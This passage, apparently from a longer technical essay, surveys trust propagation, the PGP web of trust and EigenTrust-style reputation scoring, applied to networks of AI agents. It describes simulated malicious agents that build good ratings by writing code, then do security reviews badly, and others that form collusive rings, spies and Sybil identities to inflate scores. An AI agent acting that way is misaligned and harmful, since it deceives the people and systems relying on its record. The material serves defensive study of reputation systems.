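Jøsang agrees that trust does not always pass along a chain and sets out when it can. Besides referral trust in every link but the last, a chain requires that Bob actually make a recommendation. The purpose of the last link must also be the same as, or narrower than, the purpose of every earlier one. If Alice trusts Bob as a babysitter and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic, Alice has no reason to trust Eric in either role. If she trusts someone to judge car mechanics, she can use that person's advice when she needs a wheel changed, but someone who can only judge wheel changes cannot help her find a mechanic for the engine.

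These conditions rule out the backup key case, because Bob never recommended Carol to Alice. But they allow the garage case, where Bob did recommend Carol for the same purpose and Alice was right to think him honest and knowledgeable about cars. His recommendation misled her because Carol treated him differently from other customers. A supplier's agent that recognizes influential raters and serves them better would mislead a scoring system in the same way.

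Another solution is for the person who vouches to cover the loss if they are wrong. Christianson describes Trust\*, a form of trust in which participants underwrite one another's risks, as genuinely transitive. If Bob promises to compensate Alice for a bad repair, she needs to trust only his promise to pay. Bob can then seek a similar promise from whoever recommended the garage to him. Alice doesn't have to know who else is in the chain, so her not knowing is no longer the danger it was in Christianson and Harbison's original objection.

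In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, the philosopher Mark Alfano suggests that trust is transitive when it works as it should: if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. Few communities come close to this ideal. According to *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, those that do tend to be small, with three to fifteen members.

### How much each link costs

Even when a chain meets Jøsang's conditions, Alice should be less sure of Eric than Bob is, because Bob may be wrong. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, calculate how much less. They divide an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. Let Alice's opinion of Bob as an adviser be (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁) and Bob's opinion of Eric be (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂). Alice's opinion of Eric is then

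belief = *b*₁ × *b*₂

disbelief = *b*₁ × *d*₂

uncertainty = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁ × *u*₂

Alice adopts Bob's view only to the extent that she believes in him as an adviser, and the rest becomes uncertainty. Suppose her opinion of Bob's advice is poor, at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and Bob's opinion of Eric is good, at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Her opinion of Eric is then (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), so Bob's praise leaves her almost as uncertain about Eric as before and doesn't turn her against him. Jøsang and colleagues also give a formula for an adviser who always says the opposite of what he thinks, but they doubt that it makes sense over more than two links.

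If every link has a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, five links leave a belief of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The other 0.41 is uncertainty, not a 41% chance that Eric is a bad mechanic. To get the probability that he is good, Alice multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate (the chance that a mechanic is good when she knows nothing about him) and adds the result to her belief. With a base rate of one half, the probability is about 0.80 after five links, 0.86 after three and just over 0.90 after two. If Alice could lose nine times what she could gain, she would need a probability of at least 0.9, so she could accept a recommendation through two links but not through three.

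GnuPG's rule does not reduce trust gradually with distance. If every introducer in the chain is fully trusted, a key five steps away is as valid as one the user signed personally, but a key six steps away is not accepted as valid. If each step is 90% reliable and errors are independent, only 59% of five-step chains contain no mistake. Some newer systems gradually reduce trust as it passes along a chain. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) describes one, MeritRank, which does this to limit what an attacker can gain from fake identities.

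Discounting advice also requires an estimate of how trustworthy the adviser is, which is difficult when the adviser is a stranger. Jøsang and colleagues imagine a visitor who asks the first passer-by for a good mechanic in a town known for honest citizens. The visitor could reasonably assume a 99% chance that the advice is honest. If the passer-by is completely sure that a mechanic is good, the formula for this case gives the visitor a belief of 0.99 that the mechanic is good, even though the visitor has no evidence about the passer-by. The problem can grow as chains lengthen, so they suggest that it may be safer to use such assumptions only at the last link.

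### Why independent paths matter

Trust weakens as a chain gets longer, but additional chains to the same key can strengthen it, which is why GnuPG accepts three marginally trusted introducers in place of one fully trusted one. Suppose each of three introducers would sign a false key 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three sign it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If two of them copy the third, all three sign it in 20% of cases, and the two extra signatures add no evidence.

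GnuPG counts signatures but does not check whether they are independent. In an exchange quoted in *How to find and verify a trust path?* (Jägenstedt, 2013), Philip Jägenstedt proposed giving marginal trust to every key and requiring a number of signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive that many people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, an OpenPGP developer, replied that one person can hold many keys. Someone with enough keys could supply all the signatures alone, using what the reputation literature calls Sybil identities.

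Separate people can also make the same mistake. Three users who meet a stranger at the same event may all accept the same forged driving licence. The chains can also share an earlier link. If Ana accepted the keys of three marginally trusted friends only because Ben had signed them, a dishonest Ben could have made false keys in all three names and used them to sign a false key for Gus. GnuPG would then count Ben as three introducers.

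The same issue arises with reports about conduct. Jøsang and colleagues add up the evidence from two observers if they saw different events, and average it if they saw the same ones. For example, suppose two buyers each report eight good dealings with a supplier. The beta rule gives the supplier a score of 17/18, or 0.94, if these were 16 different dealings, but the score should be 0.9 if both buyers were describing the same eight.

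Jøsang and colleagues also quantify the effect that Coleman saw among the Columbia professors, who mistook repeated opinions for independent ones. In their example, person A tells six others an opinion with a belief of 0.7. Each of the six in turn combines everything they have heard, as if the opinions were independent, and recommends the result to those further down the line. They all trust one another's advice with a belief of 0.7. The last person, G, ends up with a belief of 0.76, higher than A's own, although only A had any original information. If G had counted only what A said, the belief would have been 0.49. The belief can grow stronger still if the opinion returns to A. Jøsang and colleagues call this mass hysteria.

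Jøsang's remedy is to pass recommendations on unaltered. If Claire recommends Eric to Bob, Bob should give Alice Claire's recommendation rather than his own opinion based on it. Alice can then see when two recommendations come from the same person. A single trust score usually does not show where the reports behind it came from.

### What became of the web of trust

The web of trust was demanding to use. According to GnuPG's wiki, most people don't want to maintain lists of trusted introducers, and without such lists the program can verify only the keys they have signed themselves. GnuPG's handbook, in *Building your web of trust*, describes the need for enough users and signatures as a social problem rather than a technical one.

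Many users also kept keys of people they had never met or written to. Jøsang argued that this defeated PGP's trust system and reduced the program to a purely mechanical encryption tool, because users can meaningfully rate only people they know. Finney had expected people to collect long lists of signatures in the hope that a correspondent would recognize one of the names. He also expected central services that would sign strangers' keys, and mentioned one that did so when it received a signed cheque.

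The web connected only a small share of keys. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2011), by Alexander Ulrich, Ralph Holz and colleagues, analysed a December 2009 snapshot of the public keyservers, from which users download one another's keys. The snapshot held about 2.7 million keys, but the largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other had about 45,000, less than 2% of the total. Even within this group, a chain of signatures was useful only to someone who trusted the introducers along it.

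In June 2019, attackers exploited the way the main network of keyservers stored signatures. Anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's consent, and the servers never deleted anything, a design meant to stop governments from removing keys. The attackers attached tens of thousands of bogus signatures to the keys of Gillmor and of Robert J. Hansen, another long-standing contributor to the OpenPGP community. Whether or not anyone trusted them, there were so many signatures that GnuPG could stall when a user downloaded one of the keys, and neither owner could remove them from the servers.

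GnuPG's developers responded in July 2019 by making the program ignore other people's signatures on keys downloaded from keyservers, unless the user changed the setting. A new keyserver, keys.openpgp.org, had opened the month before. It published an email address with a key only after its owner had confirmed the address, and it left out signatures by other people. These changes blocked the attack but also removed the signatures that the web of trust needed. The main pool of older keyservers closed in 2021.

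Other methods now do parts of the same job. With Web Key Directory, a mail program fetches a person's key from the domain in their email address, so the user relies on whoever runs that domain. With trust on first use, a program remembers the first key it receives for an address and warns the user if that key later changes. This helps people recognize past correspondents, but it doesn't protect first contact between strangers, which was the problem PGP's signatures were meant to solve. Linux kernel developers, many of whom know one another through their work, still maintain a web of trust for their own keys, and their guidance is to use it together with trust on first use.

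## One score for the whole network: EigenTrust

PGP users decide individually whose signatures to rely on, so two of them can reach different conclusions about the same key. EigenTrust instead calculates one trust score for each member of a network, and everyone gets the same score. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents it as a method for file-sharing networks, where users' computers, called peers, download files directly from one another. Some peers answered almost any request with a decoy file that was damaged or did not work. Because such a peer could produce an unlimited number of decoys, Kamvar and colleagues set out to identify bad peers rather than bad files.

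### From ratings to shares

After each download, a peer rates the source 1 for a satisfactory file or −1 for an unsatisfactory one. Peer *i*'s local rating of peer *j* is the sum of these:

*s*ᵢⱼ = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads

If the network added up everyone's local ratings, a malicious peer could inflate a friend's score by claiming a million good downloads from it. ERC-8004, the registry standard for AI agents, leaves this problem to whoever uses its data. According to Xiong and colleagues, it accepts feedback values between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸ and does not calculate a score, so one extreme value could determine a simple average.

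EigenTrust avoids this by turning each peer's ratings into shares of a fixed total. It replaces negative ratings with zero and divides the others by their sum:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / (sum of max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0) over all peers *k*)

A peer that rates three others 6, 2 and −5 gives them 0.75, 0.25 and 0 of its trust. The shares a peer gives always add up to 1, however large its ratings are. If it has no positive ratings, all its trust goes to the pre-trusted agents, a small set that the system treats as honest from the start.

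### Asking friends of friends

A peer can learn about strangers by asking the peers it has dealt with and weighting each answer by its trust in whoever gave it. Peer *i*'s trust in a stranger *k* is then

*t*ᵢₖ = sum of *c*ᵢⱼ × *c*ⱼₖ over all peers *j*

If *i* gives *j* a share of 0.75 and *j* gives *k* a share of 0.4, this path contributes 0.3 to *i*'s score for *k*. Peer *i* can then ask its friends' friends, then their friends, and so on. The matrix *C* contains all the shares, with one row for each rater. Each further round multiplies the current scores by *C*ᵀ, which is *C* with its rows and columns swapped. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same scores, regardless of whom it asked first. This list of scores is the principal left eigenvector of *C*, which gives the algorithm its name.

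A peer's ratings now count in proportion to its own score, which it earned by supplying good files. EigenTrust therefore treats functional trust as evidence of referral trust. Kamvar and colleagues argue that a peer that supplies genuine files will probably rate others honestly too.

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) rely on the same premise in *EigenBench*, which uses EigenTrust to combine language models' judgments of one another's values. They doubt that the premise holds for every trait. Kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but plainspoken models may not be better judges of plain speaking. In one test, 15 models judged one another's answers to graduate-level science questions without seeing the correct answers. The resulting scores ranked 93 of the 105 pairs of models correctly. But the scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, so the judges had fairly similar weights, and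 a simple average might have done about as well. The test therefore gives little evidence that better models are better judges.

### Pre-trusted agents

The full algorithm repeats this update until the scores stop changing:

new *t* = (1 − *a*) × *C*ᵀ*t* + *a* × *p*

Here *t* is the list of current scores, *a* is a constant between 0 and 1, and *p* is a list that gives each pre-trusted agent an equal share of 1 and everyone else zero. In each round, the pre-trusted agents receive a fraction *a* of the total score directly, and the peers' ratings determine how the rest is distributed.

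The scores also describe a random walk. A walker starts at a pre-trusted agent. At each step, it returns to a pre-trusted agent with probability *a*. Otherwise, it moves to a peer that the current agent has rated, choosing each peer with probability equal to the current agent's share for that peer. A peer's score is the long-run fraction of time the walker spends there.

The returns protect the network from collusive rings, whose members rate one another highly no matter how they behave. If a walker entered a ring whose members trusted only one another, it would never leave without the returns, and the ring would end up with the whole score. The returns always get the walker out, but a ring that attracts some trust from outside can still multiply that trust.

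PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, has the same form. Seliuchenko (2026) explains in *TrustFlow* that the standard version restarts the walk at a random page on the web. In a reputation system, that would give every new identity some score just for joining. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of restart in a simulated network of service agents that included a malicious ring. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time when agents chose providers at random and 4% under EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents. When the walk could restart anywhere, attacks succeeded 23% of the time, so using the scores was worse than choosing at random.

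Much therefore depends on who chooses the pre-trusted agents. Kamvar and colleagues suggest picking very few, such as the network's designers, because the scores become unreliable if even one of them belongs to a ring. They leave open how best to choose these agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents write and review, would let administrators endorse them. Chang and colleagues propose a version where the walk restarts from human judgments. In each case, somebody outside the calculation has to decide whom to trust first, as in PGP.

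### A network of four agents

Suppose A is the only pre-trusted agent and *a* is 0.2. A has had ten good dealings with B and ten with C, so it gives each of them half its trust. B gives all its trust to A. C divides its trust equally between B and D, and D gives all its trust to A.

The calculation starts with a score of 1 for A and 0 for the others. After one round, A has 0.2, B and C have 0.4 each, and D still has 0. In the second round, D receives half of C's score, reduced by a fifth, which gives it 0.16. By the eighth round, every score is within 0.006 of its final value. The table gives the final scores and shows how three separate changes affect them.

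| Situation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.472 | 0.264 | 0.189 | 0.075 |
| A has 20 more good dealings with B | 0.510 | 0.347 | 0.102 | 0.041 |
| A moves all its trust to B | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| D is pre-trusted instead of A | 0.377 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.260 |

If ten bad dealings with C reduce A's rating of C to zero, all of A's trust moves to B. C's score then falls to zero, and so does D's. Nobody has reported anything new about D, and C still rates it as highly as before, but C's ratings no longer carry any weight.

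It can be right to ignore C, because an agent that cheats its customers might also vouch for an accomplice. But the calculation treats D the same whether D is an accomplice or an honest agent whose only customer happened to be C. A second supporter would have protected D. If B had divided its trust equally between A and D all along, D's score would have fallen only from 0.164 to 0.151 when A dropped C.

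An agent's score can also fall when nobody has had a bad experience. In the table's second row, A does more business with B. C's share of A's trust falls from a half to a quarter, and the scores of C and D fall by almost half.

### Who does the calculation

A central server could run EigenTrust, but Kamvar and colleagues wanted the peers to compute the scores themselves. In their basic distributed version, each peer calculates its own score. In each round, it collects a contribution from every peer that has downloaded from it. Each contribution is the sender's score multiplied by the share of trust the sender gives that peer. The peer then applies the update rule and sends its own contributions to the peers it has rated. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

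Since a malicious peer could lie about its own score, the secure version has other peers, called score managers, manage it instead. The network picks them with hash functions, which turn a peer's identifier into effectively random positions in a shared address space. The peers responsible for those positions manage the score. Peers cannot choose their positions or find out whose scores they manage, so a ring cannot easily arrange to score its own members. Each peer has several score managers, and a majority vote settles disagreements, but a ring with more than 40% of the network could still influence the results.

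### From scores to choices

The obvious way to use the scores, downloading from the highest scorer that has the file, lets an early lead keep growing. Kamvar and colleagues simulated this with 20 good peers and no malicious ones. Whichever peer got ahead early received more requests, which raised its score and brought still more requests, until it was on course to supply virtually every file it could. A different peer won in each run, so its success reflected luck more than merit.

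They therefore let peers choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. The busiest peer then handled 8% of downloads, compared with 5% under an equal division. Spreading the work this way did not raise the share of bad downloads.

Choosing in proportion to scores would still shut out newcomers, who start at zero, so EigenTrust chooses a peer with a score of zero 10% of the time. In the four-agent example, this would give D a way back. If B tried D and was satisfied, part of B's trust would flow to D, and D's score would become positive again. These choices keep producing evidence about agents that a strict gate would never try.

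The drawback is that peers with bad records share the same pool. An attacker can also fill it with thousands of Sybil identities, each of which sends one bad file and disappears. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that hardly anyone chooses them. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring users to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot. That was reasonable in 2003, but it doesn't suit networks of AI agents because their honest newcomers are also computers.

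### Lone cheats, rings and spies

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated networks with about 60 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. They gave the malicious peers several advantages. Malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected members when they joined and answered a fifth of the most popular requests. Good peers accidentally supplied a bad file 5% of the time. Each result is the average of five runs, and the researchers assumed that the score managers calculated correctly.

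In the first attack, malicious peers acted alone. They always supplied bad files and gave good ratings to any peer that did the same. Kamvar and colleagues raised the malicious peers' share of the network from zero to 70%, and bad downloads stayed at around 10% under EigenTrust.

In the second attack, the malicious peers formed a ring in which each gave all its trust to the next. When 40% of peers belonged to the ring, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Good peers had no reason to rate the ring's members well, so the ring received almost no trust from outside. Kamvar and colleagues note that the ring would have scored much higher in a network without pre-trusted peers. They attribute most of the remaining bad downloads to good peers' mistakes. The 10% chance reserved for peers with zero scores probably explains some of the rest, since those peers include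 known cheats.

A ring can get trust from outside by supplying some good files. In the third attack, 20 malicious peers did this in a network with 53 good ones. They did the most damage when half their files were good, with 28% of all downloads being bad. However, this meant supplying many good files, which an attacker who wants to disrupt file sharing would rather not do.

In the fourth attack, some malicious peers act as spies, which supply only good files and give all their trust to partners that supply only bad ones. The spies' scores don't fall because their own files are good. They exploit the assumption that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings. In a network with 63 good peers and 40 malicious ones, attackers using spies caused about 5,000 bad downloads while supplying about 500 good files. The ring in the third attack caused about 2,500 bad downloads while supplying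 the same number of good files. Kamvar and colleagues concluded that attackers would probably prefer to use spies, but the comparison is uneven because the ring had only half as many members. Their results also show that 40 malicious peers with no spies among them caused almost as many bad downloads as groups that included spies, while supplying only about 100 good files.

*New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, 2007) found spies much more dangerous. The paper used the same kind of simulator, with 100 good peers, five pre-trusted peers and a 2% error rate for good peers. The table shows the percentage of downloads that were bad under EigenTrust.

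| Malicious share of peers | Ring | Ring that supplies some good files | Spies and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 23% |
| 25% | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| 50% | 10% | 22% | 56% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 25% | 60% |

The figures for rings broadly agree with those of Kamvar and colleagues, but the figures for spies do not, and it is unclear which difference between the simulations explains this. Donato and colleagues reduced bad downloads to 2% or 3% in all these cases by also letting negative ratings spread and penalizing peers that gave known cheats good ratings.

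EigenTrust also handled the subtler attacks poorly in a later simulation by Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023). They modelled an online marketplace with 100 users, 10 of them attackers, in which buyers and sellers rated each other. The attackers behaved honestly at first to build up their scores. Once they began cheating, the scores of lone cheats fell towards zero, and those of an ordinary ring rose sharply before declining. Scores rose and stayed high for a ring that sometimes gave good service and for a group with spies, even though the network had 32 pre-trusted users.

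Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust offers no defence against a peer that sends one virus in every hundred files. The peer's ratings are almost perfect, since 99 of every 100 customers are satisfied. But by the formula in the first section, a user should avoid that peer if the harm from a virus is more than 99 times the benefit of a good file.

### What a score does not tell a buyer

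Because EigenTrust replaces negative ratings with zero, a peer gives the same share of its trust to a stranger as to someone who has cheated it 20 times. A newcomer and a known cheat can therefore both have a score of zero. One advantage is that a cheat with a zero score gains nothing by whitewashing, or returning under a new name. But a buyer might want to take a small risk on the newcomer and none on the cheat, and it can't tell them apart by their scores.

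Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer could mix the shared scores with its own shares to avoid another peer that serves everyone else well but has treated it badly. Its own shares also don't distinguish strangers from cheats, so it would still need to keep its original ratings to tell them apart.

The scores are also relative. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average is 0.01 among 100 peers and 0.001 among 1,000. The four agents would have the same scores whether every dealing had gone well or 40% had gone badly, as long as the ratings stayed in the same proportions, so B's score of 0.264 does not mean that B behaves well 26% of the time. A buyer can use EigenTrust to compare two suppliers, but not to check whether the better one passes a gate that requires a 90% chance of good conduct.

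EigenTrust can also rank an agent with a long, mixed record above one with a short, clean record. An agent with 1,000 good dealings and 400 bad ones with a customer gets a local rating of 600, while an agent with ten good dealings and no bad ones gets 10, so the customer gives the first agent 60 times as much trust. The beta rule from the first section would score the second agent higher, at 0.92 to the first agent's 0.71.

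### One number for different kinds of work

In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, peers had only one job, supplying genuine files. AI agents may have many jobs, and an agent can do one well and another badly. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when attackers exploit this, using a simulated network with 100 agents and five kinds of work. Malicious agents first earned good ratings by writing code, with some help from colluding raters, then moved to reviewing the security of other agents' code and did it badly.

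With a single EigenTrust score for all kinds of work, the attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 22% when agents chose at random. The score made matters worse by sending work to the attackers. Separate scores for each kind of work stopped this, but the attack still succeeded 22% of the time, the same as with random choice. Zhang and colleagues then tried a system that passed some trust between related kinds of work and confiscated the deposits of agents that were proved to have cheated. Attacks succeeded only 3% of the time, mainly because of the confiscations; without them, the figure was 33%. The system also had a false-positive rate of 55%, which, if the term has its usual meaning, means that it wrongly flagged more than half of the honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say that it is not ready for use.

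Without attackers, a single score can be good enough. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) studied 14 LLM agents on a public benchmark of everyday app tasks. Phone tasks, payments and music each had a different best agent, yet choosing agents by skill brought only a small gain over always using the best all-rounder. They found that separate scores help when agents differ greatly, evidence about each skill is scarce, and skills are related, so that an agent's record in one helps predict its performance in another.

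Xia and Wang also question whether agents need transitive trust for such work. A program can check whether an agent completed a benchmark task, and another agent that has seen the verified result does not need to trust whoever passed it on. EigenTrust's weighting of opinions is useful where no such check exists, as with subjective ratings or reports from other organizations.

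## How groups of agents inflate their scores

Under EigenTrust, a ring can multiply any trust it attracts from outside. The update rule determines by how much.

### What a closed ring gains

Suppose the members of a ring rate only one another, so they pass no trust back to outsiders, and none of them is a pre-trusted agent. Let *f* be the trust that flows in from outside. To find it, multiply each outsider's score by the share of its trust that goes to ring members, then add up the results. Let *R* be the ring's total score. In each round, the ring receives *f* from outsiders and *R* from its own members, both reduced by the factor 1 − *a*. Once the scores have settled,

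*R* = (1 − *a*) × (*f* + *R*)

Solving for *R* gives

*R* = (1 − *a*) × *f*/*a*

When *a* is 0.1, the ring's total score is 9*f*. If its members had given all their trust to outsiders instead, the same inflow would have given them a total of only 0.9*f*. The difference is tenfold because a random walker that enters the ring can leave only by returning to a pre-trusted agent. It does this with probability *a* at each step, so it spends an average of 1/*a* steps in the ring, or ten here.

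The number of members doesn't appear in the formula, so two identities can collect as much as 2,000 identities can. In the four-agent network of the previous section, where *a* was 0.2, D had a score of 0.075. Suppose D withdraws its trust from A and creates a second identity, E, and the two give each other all their trust. D's score rises to 0.161, and E gets 0.129 although nobody has ever dealt with it. C, the only agent that vouched for D, falls from 0.189 to 0.145 and now ranks below D.

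A larger *a* reduces the gain but also shortens the reach of honest trust. The table's third column gives the ring's share of all scores if outsiders direct 5% of their trust to it. This share accounts for the fall in outsiders' scores as the ring's score rises. The last column shows how much trust remains after passing through five links.

| Value of *a* | Ring's score as a multiple of *f* | Ring's share of all scores | Trust left after five links |
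|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 49% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 31% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 3% |

When *a* is 0.5, the ring's score is no larger than the trust it receives. But the pre-trusted agents hold at least half of the total score, and an honest agent five links from them gets almost nothing. Raising *a* to weaken rings therefore also lowers the scores of honest agents that the pre-trusted agents and their close contacts don't know.

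Adjusting *a* doesn't help if a pre-trusted agent joins the ring, because the ring then also keeps that agent's share of the restarts. If one of five pre-trusted agents is corrupt, it adds 0.2 to the ring's total score at any value of *a*.

### Copying the whole network

One party can form a ring alone by using Sybil identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts Cheng and Friedman's 2005 proof that no symmetric reputation function is immune to such identities. A reputation function is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, so that agents who swapped places in the pattern would also swap scores.

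The proof can be sketched in four steps.

1. Take any network in which one agent, Top, has a higher score than another agent, Mallory.
2. Mallory creates a new identity for every agent in the network, and these identities rate one another exactly as the originals do.
3. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function has no way to tell which half is the original, so it must give Top and Top's copy the same score.
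4. Mallory controls the copy, and so owns an identity that ranks level with Top.

This argument applies to every symmetric function except those that give every agent the same score, which are useless for choosing a partner. Xia and Wang note that the theorem covers PageRank-style scores. It does not apply to EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents, because the calculation treats those agents differently from everyone else.

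The theorem shows that an attack always exists, but the attack may be expensive. Copying a network of 10,000 agents takes 10,000 identities and all the ratings among them. This requirement offers little protection on a platform where each identity or rating costs a fraction of a cent.

### Scores from where the observer stands

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions are proof against Sybil identities. One way to break the symmetry is to calculate scores separately for each observer, starting from the agents it has dealt with. According to *MeritRank* (2022), such a personalized mechanism gives an agent a positive reputation only if a path leads to it from the observer. No path leads from any honest observer to Mallory's copied network, so all its members score zero. In PGP's web of trust, each user's chains similarly start from that user's own key.

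This stops an attacker from creating reputation out of nothing, but not from multiplying reputation it already has. If an observer runs EigenTrust with itself as the only pre-trusted agent, the ring formula still applies, and *f* is the trust that reaches the ring from the observer's side. One acquaintance who trusts a ring member is enough to make *f* positive. *MeritRank* finds that three personalized mechanisms that earlier researchers had considered tolerant of Sybil identities are all open to attack.

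Other systems give each link a fixed capacity for trust and score an agent by the largest amount that can flow from the observer to that agent. *AgentValve* gives an example in which honest agents extend two links, each with a capacity of 10, to a region that an attacker controls. The attacker can add identities and give the links among them capacities of 1,000, but no more than 20 can flow in from outside. A ring therefore can't multiply its inflow as it can under EigenTrust.

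However, several identities may be able to claim the same flow. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studies networks where agents report the work they do for one another and nobody can verify the reports. It starts with a mechanism that ignores any report by an agent currently asking for help, so that agents can't gain by exaggerating their own contributions. The mechanism still fails when an agent creates extra identities. In one example, agent J does ten units of work for agent I and receives ten in return, so neither owes the other anything. J then creates three identities and reports that each has done ten units of work for J. Ten units can flow from each identity through J to I, so agent I credits each identity with ten units.

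If three honest agents had really worked for J, I would have seen exactly the same reports. Seuken and Parkes say a mechanism has strong transitive trust if an observer that trusts J enough will help any number of agents J vouches for, without reducing its help to one because it helps another. They proved that every accounting mechanism with this property is open to the strongest kind of Sybil attack. A mechanism with a weaker form of transitive trust can withstand that kind, but it remains open to a weaker kind as long as it passes on any trust. Their proofs assume that trust comes only from work done within the system, so networks that can draw on strong outside social ties may do better.

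*AgentValve* makes identities share the flow. When it approves a payment, it reserves capacity on every link along the path, so two identities can't use the same trust at the same time. Good feedback releases the capacity for later payments, and bad feedback removes it permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, on a network derived from Ethereum transactions, honest agents' potential losses stayed within the limit set by the trust they had extended to the attacker. The system works without identifying the Sybil identities, but it requires an initial set of agents assumed to be honest, and approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21.

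That cost is high relative to the payments agents usually make. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services automatically. The median payment was one cent.

Ramji and colleagues used these payments in place of ratings. Suppose one buyer already pays provider P, and a second buyer pays both P and an unfamiliar provider, Q. The first buyer's score for Q then rises, by an amount limited by what the second buyer spent at P. An attacker who owns Q can create thousands of buyers that pay Q, losing only the transaction fees. But to connect these fake buyers to a real one, the attacker has to spend money at a provider the real buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that Q's score can't exceed the amount spent this way, however many identities the attacker creates. The proof assumes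 that the attacker owns none of the real buyer's existing providers and that Q has no honest customers.

They tested several scoring rules on 813 buyers who each went on to try a new provider. The table shows how often each rule ranked that provider first, and what an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first for all 813 buyers.

| Scoring rule | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of taking first place |
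|---|---|---|
| Count all of a provider's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count only customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Best rule based on payment flows | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The flow rule was about as accurate as counting shared customers but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. First place was hardest to reach when all customers were counted, but only because it required beating one extremely popular provider. Reaching the top 25 under that rule cost $310, compared with $554 under the flow rule.

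These amounts are modest. The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, or about $10 per buyer. An attacking provider could take first place with the largest buyer alone for $291, and would profit if it could then cheat that buyer out of more than that. The accuracy figures measure only how well the rule predicted buyers' next choices, not whether those choices were good.

Observer-relative scores also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A buyer with no payment history gets no recommendations, and a new provider stays unrated until a suitably connected buyer tries it. An observer can't tell a new honest agent from a fresh Sybil identity, because neither has any links. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from lists of approved providers.

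### Adding evidence about the work

Agents in a ring can easily rate or buy from one another, so another defence is to also count how well agents do their tasks. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC that combines two scores. The usage score reflects how often other agents choose an agent, and the competence score reflects customers' reports of its success, quality, speed, cost and safety. Both scores use random walks like EigenTrust's. The final score is a weighted product of the two, so a popular but incompetent agent ranks low.

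In a simulation, Krishanamachari and Rajesh added a clique of five to ten Sybil identities that called one another often but had mediocre ability. A ranking based on usage alone gave the clique a growing share of the total score. Under AgentRank-UC, the clique's share was much smaller and declined after the first few rounds.

In the simulation, each task's success depended on the agent's true ability, and callers reported the results accurately, so the clique could fake demand for its services but not the quality of its work. A real ring could report that every task among its members went perfectly. Krishanamachari and Rajesh list this threat and propose several defences, including audits of 1% to 5% of the relationships between agents and optional confirmations from the agents that received the calls. The simulation didn't test these defences against false reports, and a ring's members would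 confirm one another's calls.

They also proved a limit on a clique's final score, assuming that collusion leaves its competence score unchanged. The limit may be far above what the clique gets in practice. For example, if ten of 100 agents form a clique that holds a tenth of the competence score, *a* is 0.1, and the two scores have equal weight, the theorem guarantees only that the clique gets less than about 91% of the final score.

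AgentRank-UC normally restarts its random walks at any agent with equal probability. This makes newcomers visible from the start, but it also rewards Sybil identities, as standard PageRank does. If 900 of 1,000 identities belong to one closed ring, the ring holds at least 90% of the usage score even if no outsider ever calls its members. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger share of the restarts.

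### Earning a score in one skill and spending it in another

Even genuine evidence can mislead if a score carries it over to a different kind of work. In the previous section, attackers who had earned good ratings by writing code used them to get security reviews. Separate scores for each skill prevent that, but agents often have little evidence about a particular skill. Xia and Wang therefore studied a rule that borrows some evidence from related skills:

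estimate = (*β* × successes in the related skill + successes in this skill) / (*β* × tasks in the related skill + tasks in this skill)

*β* is 0.1, so a task in a related skill counts a tenth as much as a task in the skill itself. Counting related tasks can make the estimates more accurate when agents have little direct evidence in each skill.

An attacker that has done note-taking tasks perfectly and never attempted a phone task gets an estimate of 1 for phone tasks, whether it has 24 successes ((0.1 × 24) / (0.1 × 24)) or only one (0.1 / 0.1). *β* cancels out because the attacker has no direct record on phone tasks. One easy success in notes therefore gives it a higher estimate for phone tasks than any honest agent that occasionally fails.

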